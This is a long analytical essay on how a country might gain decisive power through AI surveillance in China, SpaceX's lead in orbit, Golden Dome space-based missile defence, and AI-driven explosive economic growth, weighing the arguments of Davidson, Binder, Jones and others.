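Chinese officials have strong reasons to hide bad news, since a county leader's promotion depends partly on keeping order. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield surveillance system, but local officials can use it to keep the central government uninformed. Xu describes how the system alerts local police when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, where petitioners often go to complain about local officials. The police then send someone to stop the petitioner.

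Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and companies both gain by exaggerating what their AI can do, and that some of the capabilities they describe may be propaganda. Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 advertised cameras that could supposedly measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A leader who believed such claims might overestimate how much he knew about his subjects.

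The system still depends on people, as the Stasi did, though it needs fewer of them. AI has replaced much of the work of watching people but little of the work of arresting and guarding them. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes how the government has combined digital technology with grassroots organisations. When police in Hong Kong switched on face recognition across their camera network in November 2026, they said that officers would still review whatever the software flagged (Zhao (2026), *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, in the state-run Global Times).

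### Exports and use in democracies

China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. Domestic repression has helped its firms sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that a first security contract after local unrest made a firm 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than a contract with another public body, such as a hospital. Exporting was still rare, with only 176 deals among 7,837 firms.

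Whether buyers become more repressive is much less certain. In their 2023 study, Beraja and colleagues called the evidence of exports to other autocracies anecdotal. Their later paper on international sales, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and that these purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions. This doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, since a government facing unrest may buy cameras and jail its critics in response. Buyers may also lack the identity databases and trained police that make the equipment effective in China.

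Democracies use similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites the British government's guidance on live facial recognition, which police use to look for wanted people in public places. Some American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and its estimates showed serious racial disparities. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) notes that the Israeli military has reportedly used face recognition at checkpoints in Gaza.

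Ryan and colleagues are too generous to democracies when they argue that such harms usually come from neglect there but are deliberate in China. The American government deliberately collected its citizens' phone records in bulk, and Israel's checkpoints are also deliberate. The more important difference is that democratic institutions can curb such harms once they are exposed. After Edward Snowden revealed the American programme in 2013, newspapers published the details and Congress restricted it two years later. In China the Party controls the courts, the press and the legislature, so no institution could force it to restrict its surveillance.

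### Power at home and power abroad

Surveillance works in China because the state already controls the identity records, phone networks, police and prisons, none of which it controls in other countries. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises a disclosure by Anthropic that suspected Chinese operators had used its Claude models to compile dossiers on foreign targets between December 2025 and August 2026. The targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan groups and the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. The operators collected birth dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings. Such files could help someone threaten or hack these people, but they do not enable Chinese police to arrest them abroad.

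Surveillance would matter more if a country had already defeated its rivals and had to occupy them. American planners in the 1940s had no good plan for occupying the Soviet Union, and the East India Company lost India after its own soldiers revolted. China's control of Xinjiang suggests that a modern state can use digital surveillance to control millions of people against their will, at least when they are a small minority of its population. A conqueror with the same tools might find occupation much easier than earlier empires did.

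If repression at home strengthens a country's AI industry, as in the cycle that Beraja and colleagues describe, it could help that country a little in gaining a decisive technological lead. But they studied only face recognition, and could not tell whether its growth drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI. China's position in frontier AI, which would matter far more in a contest between great powers, depends mainly on other things, such as its supply of advanced chips.

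## SpaceX, the Golden Dome and control of Earth's orbit

A satellite can pass over any country without permission. Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. The United States is ahead there because the American company SpaceX puts more mass into orbit than the rest of the world combined. The American government also wants to build the Golden Dome, a missile defence system that would include weapons in orbit, but nobody has yet built a working orbital interceptor.

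### How SpaceX got so far ahead

SpaceX made 165 Falcon launches in 2025, about half of the world's orbital launches. That was about 85% of the American total and nearly twice China's total, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). Its share of the mass launched was even higher. Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026), which uses the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's catalogue, gives it 2,330 tonnes in 2025, or 81% of the world total, and another 1,683 tonnes by 14 November 2026. By June 2026, SpaceX had launched more satellites than everyone else in history combined, according to Wall's *Launch monster* (2026). Its Starlink satellites, which provide internet access, make up roughly two-thirds of all working satellites.

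These figures overstate how much others depend on SpaceX, because the company is its own biggest customer. Starlink made up 84% of the mass SpaceX launched in 2025. Excluding Starlink, the world launched 909 tonnes that year. SpaceX carried about 370 tonnes of that, or 41%, which is a remarkable share for one company but far from a monopoly.

SpaceX's advantage comes from reusing rockets. The first stage of a Falcon 9 has nine of the rocket's ten engines and accounts for most of its cost. It separates from the upper stage after about two and a half minutes and lands upright on a pad or a ship. SpaceX first landed one in December 2015 and has since flown some first stages more than thirty times. Cheaper launches made Starlink affordable, and Starlink gave SpaceX enough cargo to launch every two or three days, which made each launch cheaper still. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*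 reports that launch costs fell more than tenfold over a couple of decades, to $1,500 per kilogram in 2021.

Other companies could see how SpaceX did this, but they were slow to copy it. Blue Origin, founded by Jeff Bezos, landed the first stage of an orbital rocket in November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX. By comparison, the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after only four years, though Stalin had a much stronger motive to catch up than Bezos did. The gap could widen again if SpaceX's larger rocket, Starship, becomes fully reusable. Stanford University reports hopes of cutting costs by another factor of 10 to 100, but notes that several Starship tests failed in 2025.

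### Data centres in orbit

In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight, and a data centre there needs no land or grid connection. A few days after the request, SpaceX acquired xAI, the AI company that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had founded in 2023. If the satellites are launched, a single owner could control the rockets, the computers and the AI that runs on them.

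Musk has suggested launching a million tonnes of such satellites a year, each tonne supplying 100 kilowatts of computing power. This would add

1,000,000 × 100 kW = 100 gigawatts a year.

But a million tonnes is about 430 times what SpaceX launched in 2025. If every launch that year had carried only data centres, those data centres would have provided 0.23 gigawatts, about as much as one large data centre on the ground. Cooling is another problem because there is no air to carry heat away. A radiator at room temperature gives off less than a kilowatt per square metre, so each 100 kilowatts would need more than 100 square metres of radiator.

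If the plan worked, it would increase SpaceX's power over AI more than the company's independence from governments. The satellites would still need launch sites, ground stations and chips from factories on Earth. The United States would also keep legal authority over any satellites it registered.

### What happened in Ukraine

Ukraine began using Starlink within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and its army soon relied on the service. The best-known dispute came that September, when Ukraine sent naval drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. Ukraine asked SpaceX to activate Starlink there for the attack, and Musk refused. The drones lost their connection and failed to reach the fleet.

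Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said that he had ordered engineers to turn off existing coverage near the Crimean coast. Isaacson later corrected this. SpaceX had never switched on coverage there, and Musk had declined to extend it. Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of the war, and later added that American sanctions on Crimea barred him from providing coverage. However, Reuters reported in 2025 that he had ordered engineers to cut existing coverage elsewhere, including parts of the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the same month as the Crimean episode. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

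SpaceX has also used its control of Starlink to help Ukraine. In early 2026 it worked with the Ukrainian government to block unregistered terminals, which disrupted Russian units that had been using the service without permission.

The most serious dispute came in October 2026, while Ukraine and the Trump administration were quarrelling over attacks on Russian oil refineries. On the night of 14 October, Ukrainian forces lost their connection on anything moving faster than 160 km/h, according to the news site LB.ua's *Наскільки Сили оборони України залежні від Starlink і які альтернативи є натомість* (2026). The speed limit affected Starshield, a military version of Starlink that the Pentagon funds and SpaceX operates. It mattered because Ukraine uses the network to control fast drones, including in its defence against Russian drones.

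No one in the United States admitted ordering the limit. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reports that Musk said the American military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on Starshield, while an anonymous White House source said the administration had nothing to do with the limit. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, said he would ask the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

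The first reports of a full recovery, on 15 October, were premature. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced on 24 October that both services had returned to their earlier speeds, after more than a week of disruption at the front. Musk then admitted that SpaceX had slowed ordinary Starlink, as the Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026) reported. He still maintained that the government controlled Starshield. He said Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using a civilian network for offensive drone strikes, an accusation Ukrainian officials disputed, according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026).

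The episode shows how much a company or its home government can hurt an ally that depends on a single network. Their leverage still fell far short of control over Ukraine, which kept fighting throughout. Using this kind of leverage also weakens it, because customers start looking for alternatives. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) reports that American allies were angry and that experts expected the American space industry to lose business. The outage also renewed a debate about whether Europe needs its own satellite networks, which Jewett (2026) covers in the podcast *What Starlink Restrictions in Ukraine Reveal About Europe’s Space Sovereignty*. But such networks will take years to build, and until then Ukraine has few good substitutes.

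### What governments can do about SpaceX

The American government has a great deal of power over SpaceX. The company needs federal licences for its launches and radio frequencies, uses government launch sites in Florida and California, and earns billions of dollars from NASA and the Pentagon. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to supervise it. In an emergency, the government could order SpaceX to put government work first, or Congress could nationalise the company.

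Using these powers would hurt the government too, because it needs SpaceX. When Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the company's contracts. Musk replied that he would retire Dragon, the capsule NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and found most too important to cancel. Stanford University warns that relying so heavily on a single company is risky for the government.

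Other governments can deny Starlink permission to operate, jam its signals or seize its local assets. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's bank accounts over unpaid fines against X, Musk's social network. Starlink at first refused an order to block X in Brazil, then complied. Ukraine was in a weaker position because it needed Starlink more than SpaceX needed its business.

Like SpaceX, the East India Company had a lead over foreigners but not over its own government. SpaceX is weaker in that it has no army. But Parliament took 85 years after its first serious intervention in the Company's affairs to end Company rule in India, and SpaceX could do a lot of damage in much less time. The greater danger for now may be that a president and the owner of SpaceX use its satellite network together, and each blames the other when something goes wrong.

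### Intercepting a missile while it is still burning

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The order required weapons in orbit that could hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning.

A long-range missile can be attacked in any of three phases. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the length of the first, the boost phase, at three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and re-enters the atmosphere less than a minute before it hits its target. America's existing interceptors in Alaska and California aim at warheads in space, where there is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones. A cheap, light decoy therefore follows the same path as a real warhead, and the defence may be unable to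 tell them apart.

A boost-phase interceptor avoids this problem by hitting the missile before it releases any decoys. The missile is also easy to see at this stage because its exhaust is bright. But the interceptor must start close enough to arrive within a few minutes, and Russia and China are too big for interceptors outside their borders to reach many of their launch sites in time. This is the main reason for putting boost-phase interceptors in orbit.

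An interceptor in low orbit can't hover over a missile field. It moves at more than 7 km per second and is soon on the other side of the world. At any moment, nearly all the interceptors are therefore out of range, and a country needs hundreds in orbit to keep one within reach of a single launch site.

### How many interceptors it would take

The physicist David Wright supplies most of the numbers needed for a rough estimate. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, assumes a boost phase of three minutes, which ends at an altitude of about 200 km, and examines interceptors in orbits of 300 to 600 km. Suppose that they orbit at 400 km, that the defence needs 45 seconds to detect the launch and work out where the missile is going, and that an interceptor then averages 4 km per second. It has 135 seconds to fly, so its range is

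4 × 135 = 540 km.

It must also descend 200 km, so it can cover a horizontal distance of about

√(540² − 200²) ≈ 500 km.

A circle with this radius covers about 785,000 square kilometres. The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, about 650 times as large. If the interceptors are spread evenly around the world, it therefore takes about 650 of them to have one, on average, within reach of a given launch.

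| Missiles launched together from one area | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 650 |
| 10 | 6,500 |
| 100 | 65,000 |

The number of interceptors needed grows with the number of missiles launched at once, because each missile needs its own interceptor within range at the same time. Interceptors over the Pacific are too far away to help. But one constellation can defend against launches from many places, since the same satellites pass over North Korea, China and Russia in turn. Choosing orbits that concentrate the satellites over the latitudes of the launch sites would reduce the total somewhat.

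In other ways the estimate is too low. If an average of one interceptor is in reach, there will sometimes be none, and a careful defender would want to fire at least two at each missile. The American Physical Society estimates that trying to stop ten solid-fuelled North Korean missiles would take about 16,000 interceptors.

Faster interceptors would hardly change the total mass that the defender needs in orbit. Doubling the speed roughly quadruples the area that each interceptor covers, so the defender needs about a quarter as many. But an interceptor that burns ordinary rocket fuel would need nearly four times the launch mass to go twice as fast.

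The attacker could also respond simply by building faster-burning missiles, which Pentagon studies cited by Wright found could finish burning in under a minute. With a 45-second delay, an interceptor would have less than 15 seconds to fly and could travel at most 60 km. That is not far enough to get down to the missile's altitude, so putting more interceptors in orbit would not help.

Wright analyzed Brilliant Swarms, a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg each, in more detail. He concluded that satellites this light could not intercept missiles. *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, a blog summary by defensehub, gives 2,490 kg as his figure for a satellite that could. Two thousand of these would weigh about 5,000 tonnes, which SpaceX would take a little over two years to launch at its 2025 rate. SpaceX's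 lead therefore makes it feasible to launch a small constellation, but not one large enough to stop a hundred missiles at once.

### What the programme costs and where it stands

The American Physical Society studied whether current or proposed defences could protect the United States from one North Korean missile, or from ten fired in quick succession, within 15 years. It judged that current systems have low capabilities and that this will probably not change. The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years, and no system has yet proved effective against a realistic long-range attack. The society did not consider Russian or Chinese missiles, which would be harder to stop.

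Supporters sometimes point to Israel's Iron Dome, which has a claimed interception rate of 80 to 90%. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* rightly replies that Iron Dome's targets are simple short-range rockets, so its success tells us little about stopping long-range missiles. A 90% interception rate saves many lives against such rockets, but in a nuclear attack the warheads that got through could still destroy several cities.

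In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that orbital interceptors to defend against one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. Cheaper launches had cut its earlier estimates by more than a third. Albon (2025) reported in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* that the interceptors are now the main expense.

A year later the CBO estimated that a system that fully carried out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome, says it will cost $185 billion over ten. The two figures describe different systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Guetlein said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing defences to protect against smaller countries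 and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology such as directed energy. The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its plans, so outsiders can't easily check the lower estimate.

The orbital interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027. The Space Force plans to pay $3.2 billion in prizes before it decides whether to order a full constellation.

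Golden Dome may run out of money. Guetlein warned in August that the effort would probably end without additional funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. In November, a Republican-led Senate committee drafted a bill that slashed a $17 billion request for the programme, according to Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026). The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

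### Why a working shield would frighten Russia and China

A country's second-strike capability depends on enough of its missiles surviving an attack and reaching their targets. Suppose a country has 300 missiles and its rival has a shield that stops 90% of incoming missiles. If the country fires all of them first, 30 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 90% on the ground, the country has only 30 left to fire, and three get through. An imperfect shield is therefore much more useful to a country that attacks first than to one that waits to be attacked.

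Even three warheads could kill millions of people, and few governments would accept that risk. But a country facing a rival with a shield can't be sure the rival wouldn't accept it. Its leaders may fear that in a crisis the rival will threaten a first strike and expect them to give in. If the shield were nearly perfect, its owner could threaten anyone without fear of nuclear retaliation by missile, and would be much closer to a decisive strategic advantage than the United States was in 1949. The owner would still have to defend against bombs delivered in other ways and occupy the countries it defeated.

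Russia and China don't need to know whether the Golden Dome works before responding to it. They condemned it in a joint statement in May 2025. Russia has developed an underwater nuclear drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile that a boost-phase defence couldn't stop. Wright reports that Russia's new Yars-M missile gives each warhead its own small engine, so they can all separate quickly. In 2021, China tested a weapon that travelled part of the way round the Earth in orbit before gliding to its target. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, up from about 200 in 2020. Much of this began before Trump's order, so the Golden Dome can't have caused it, though both countries had worried about American missile defences since the United States left the treaty limiting them in 2002.

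They could also attack the interceptor satellites, which follow predictable paths. A cheap short-range missile could destroy a few of them shortly before a launch, opening a gap in the defense. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, conclude that both countries could easily develop effective countermeasures.

The attacker's response is usually cheaper too. By the estimate above, each extra missile in one launch area requires 650 more interceptors. Even at an extremely low price of $5 million each, these would cost over $3 billion, and the defender would have to replace them every few years. A country with a vastly larger economy than the attacker's might be able to afford this, but one with an economy of similar size could not keep up as the attacker added missiles.

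The more immediate danger is an arms race that leaves everybody less safe. The American Physical Society observes that a defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately. A government that fears losing its missiles may also launch them sooner in a crisis. AI might also threaten a deterrent in other ways, by helping to find submarines or disrupt command systems.

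### Would control of low orbit mean control of the Earth?

The strategist Everett Dolman argued in *Astropolitik* (2002) that the United States should seize military control of low Earth orbit. He adapted a formula by the geographer Halford Mackinder, who had written that whoever ruled Eastern Europe would command the world. In Dolman's version, "who controls low-Earth orbit controls near-Earth space", and whoever controls near-Earth space dominates the planet. Everything on its way to a higher orbit must first pass through low orbit. A country with enough weapons there could keep control of it by shooting down other countries' rockets before they reached space.

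Dolman wanted the United States to leave the Outer Space Treaty, put weapons in orbit and decide who could launch. Under his plan, other countries could still use space for peaceful trade. He thought that a liberal democracy would be a benign guardian and that the alternative might be control by a worse state. The political scientist Daniel Deudney fears the concentration of power that Dolman recommends. Dolman's proposal depends heavily on the United States remaining a benign liberal democracy, because every later government would inherit the weapons, including one that abolished elections.

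In *War in Space* (2020), Bleddyn Bowen, a scholar of space warfare, compares orbit to a coastline, which is useful to armies on land and within range of their weapons. He rejects the idea that orbit is the "high ground". Unlike a soldier on a hill, who can stay there and shoot down at an enemy who has to climb, a satellite can't stay in one place, and an enemy can predict its path and attack it from the ground. Bowen thinks that satellites matter a great deal because they help forces on Earth to communicate, navigate and find targets, but that wars are still decided on Earth and control of space is usually partial and temporary.

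Bowen's description fits the evidence better. Starlink has helped Ukraine keep fighting but has not won it the war, and orbital interceptors would be vulnerable to the countries they were meant to contain. The United States already has a large lead in orbit but does not dominate Russia or China.

But Dolman's blockade would be much easier than missile defence. A rocket on its way to orbit burns for about eight minutes, not three. With the same interceptor speed and delay as before, each satellite would have a range of about 1,700 km, and some 55 satellites would on average keep one within reach of any launch site. A country also launches satellites one or two at a time from a few well-known places, so the blockader would not face a salvo of a hundred. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that orbital interceptors could be used in this way to deny other countries access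 to space. (Deliberately filling orbits with debris could also block launches, but would endanger the blockader's own satellites.)

Such a blockade could turn a temporary lead in space into a lasting one. Starting it would be the hard part, because shooting down a Chinese or Russian rocket would be an act of war against a country that could shoot back at the satellites and would still have its nuclear missiles.

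## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes a less confrontational route to dominance than a blockade of space. A country that led in AI might grow so much faster than everyone else that it eventually produced more than 99% of the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country, either the United States or China, probably could do this, but only if it made a great effort to stop its technology from spreading.

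### Why AGI might make growth accelerate

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. They can build more machines but not more workers, and extra machines add little without people to run them. AGI and capable robots would remove this limit, because factories could manufacture their own labour. More output would pay for more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. Davidson expects this loop to cause superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises over time.

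In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson argued that a similar loop operated for most of history. New ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. By his figures, which are rough for early periods, the growth rate of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, income per person in the leading countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI could restore the loop, because higher output would buy more AI workers, much as it once fed more people. Davidson judged it plausible, but far from certain, that world output would grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100.

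*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) divides the process into stages, starting with an intelligence explosion. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while on the trends of early 2025, AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, as models became more capable and companies ran more of them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total research effort would have to double roughly every year to produce a technology explosion, with a century of progress in ten years. The estimate accounts for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. In their cautious scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches human researchers, a ten-million-fold increase in total. Slow physical experiments would offset some of that increase, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more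 likely than not.

An industrial explosion comes last, when robots can make more robots with little human labour. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and, by working almost around the clock, replaces about five workers who each earn $50,000 a year. If it costs $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in less than six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could double every few years or even months. They add that doubling times of days or weeks may eventually be possible, because fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. But this comparison is a weak guide to how fast an economy could grow, because making robots requires chip factories, unlike breeding fruit flies.

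Official statistics offer a firmer basis for an estimate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used 2017 American tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He replaced human workers with robots and computer chips, assumed no new technology, and calculated how fast such an economy could copy itself. Its output would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Growth would start more slowly, because the world has few suitable robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time.

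### How a lead in size turns into dominance

Davidson illustrates superexponential growth with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k sets the overall pace. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so bigger economies grow faster. Let k be 0.01 and time be in years, and compare a country that starts with an output of 8 with one that starts at 1. (The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's.)

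| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Ratio if both grow exponentially at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.11 | 36 | 8 |
| 12 | 200 | 1.14 | 176 | 8 |

Both countries follow the same path, but the larger one is 87.5 years further along it. That lead stays the same length but becomes more valuable as growth speeds up. In Davidson's more modest example, the leader starts only 50% bigger, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as the other country.

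The formula can't hold for long. In the table, the larger country's output would become infinite halfway through year 13, and energy and materials would run short before that. Output could still grow a lot before reaching those limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply 100 times the energy people use now.

Binder's estimate supports rapid growth but not, by itself, Davidson's conclusion. Binder's economy doubles at a constant rate because he assumes that technology doesn't improve. A country that starts two years before an equal rival gets four times the rival's production, as he points out, but the ratio then stays at four. The ratio would keep rising only if technology kept improving so that each doubling took less time than the one before.

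### Why most economists expect no explosion

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year up to 2050. The survey also asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. The economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected growth of only about 3.5% a year, though they considered anything from 1% to 7% reasonably likely in 2050.

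They gave several reasons. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after people began using them widely. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and some work will still need people. Ageing populations and trade wars could offset part of the gains. Several economists also noted that no developed economy has sustained growth of 10% or more. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because no past economy could manufacture workers, as one with advanced AI and robots might.

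The argument about bottlenecks is the strongest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that total output depends on the "weak links", the tasks an economy does worst. A simple case of their model has two tasks:

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

In an economy with two tasks, if each task has an output of 2, total output is 1. If AI does the first task in unlimited quantities, total output rises only to 2, because people still do the second task as slowly as before. In their simulations, if AI continues the past pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority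 of weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

Binder accepts the logic but thinks it causes only a short delay. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects that machines would be able to do the last task too by then. He also counts physical goods such as steel and machines, while the economists were forecasting gross domestic product (GDP), which could rise much more slowly if those goods became very cheap. Physical production matters more than GDP for military power.

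The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do nearly everything. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the history of automation, while Binder and Davidson assume AGI already exists. If AGI and capable robots arrive, Binder's argument seems stronger because it is based on what factories use. The economists' arguments are more convincing as reasons to expect a slow start, which would give other countries time to catch up.

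### Trade and the need for a majority

Davidson's formula assumes that countries don't trade with each other, but they do. If many countries trade freely with each other, the size of the whole bloc determines how fast they grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose every country gets AGI at once, and the United States cuts itself off while the rest of the world keeps trading. With k = 0.01 and starting outputs of 1 and 3, the American share of world output falls from 25% to less than 5% after 30 years.

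Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. A country with that share could stop trading with the rest and still pull ahead. Its threat to do so would be credible, so it could also insist on trade deals that preserved its lead.

A narrow majority of world output would take a long time to become an overwhelming one, however. If two blocs start with 51% and 49% and grow by the same formula, the larger is only about five times the size of the smaller by the time its own output has grown 100-fold, which is still far from 99% of the world.

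To show that the United States could reach a majority, Davidson uses Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Multiplying America's share by eight would give 200%, which is impossible. He instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which changes it from 1:3 to 8:3. America's share would then be

8 / (8 + 3) ≈ 73%.

It is right to compare a country's output with the rest of the world's, because that ratio can rise without limit, while a share of world output can't. Britain's ratio rose from 1:99 to 8:92, a factor of 8.6. The same factor would take China from about 20% of world output to two-thirds.

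The history behind the factor of eight is less convincing. Much of Britain's rise came before the Industrial Revolution, and common estimates put its share of world output at about 3% in 1700. From then until 1900, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rose only 2.8-fold. The same increase would take the United States to 48%, just short of a majority. So the 70% figure shows that a majority is possible, but it is a weak forecast.

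A group of allies might not need to grow to produce more than half of the world's output. Davidson lists the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. Together they produce 50.5%, so losing any one member would leave the group without a majority.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips, for example, requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, factories in Taiwan, and many other specialised suppliers. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what ASML already knows before it could make more of the best chips.

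Davidson replies that a break would hurt both sides. If everyone's output fell to a third, a country that had 60% of the world's output would still have that share. He thinks the leading country would more likely separate gradually, replacing its foreign suppliers while it continues to grow. And if output were doubling every year or faster, the country might accept a temporary loss to gain lasting dominance.

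His example assumes that the damage would be equal. If the leader's output instead fell by two-thirds and everyone else's by half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become an even 20 to 20. A country whose strength lay in AI might well suffer most from a chip shortage. But the danger would shrink as the country learned to make its own chips, and AGI should help it learn faster.

### Copying the leader

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover for itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. In AI, OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made it much easier for others to build similar models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. It would be even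 harder to stop other countries from copying robots, because they could obtain one and take it apart.

Businesses in the leading country would also have strong reasons to share. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several American companies competed for the work, the Germans might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

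To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, including sales to other democracies. Each ban would make the United States poorer in the short run, and many Americans would object to excluding friendly countries in order to dominate them. Davidson thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would attempt this together against authoritarian countries, by extending existing export controls on AI chips. China and its partners could do the same if China led.

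Daniel Kokotajlo, who used the conquistadors as a precedent for an AI takeover, replied that diffusion might be too slow to matter, because people copy at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal, a rival six months behind would be about 50 years behind by ordinary standards, and whatever it copied would already be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because few humans would know the secrets. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thinks a lead of years would definitely be enough and months might be.

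Davidson answered that the others would also copy faster because they would have AI too, either slightly older models of their own or models bought from the leader. He conceded that this might not be fast enough. He estimated that in a very rapid intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But progress in AI software must eventually level off, and the followers would then catch up. If the industrial explosion still had years to run, they could join it. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industry by then. Who is right depends on whether robots and factories can multiply several times over before the leader loses its advantage in AI, and nobody has good evidence about that yet.

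### How far apart countries are in 2026

The size of the AI gap is better documented. According to the research group Epoch AI, the most capable model has been American at every point since 2023, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been only four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

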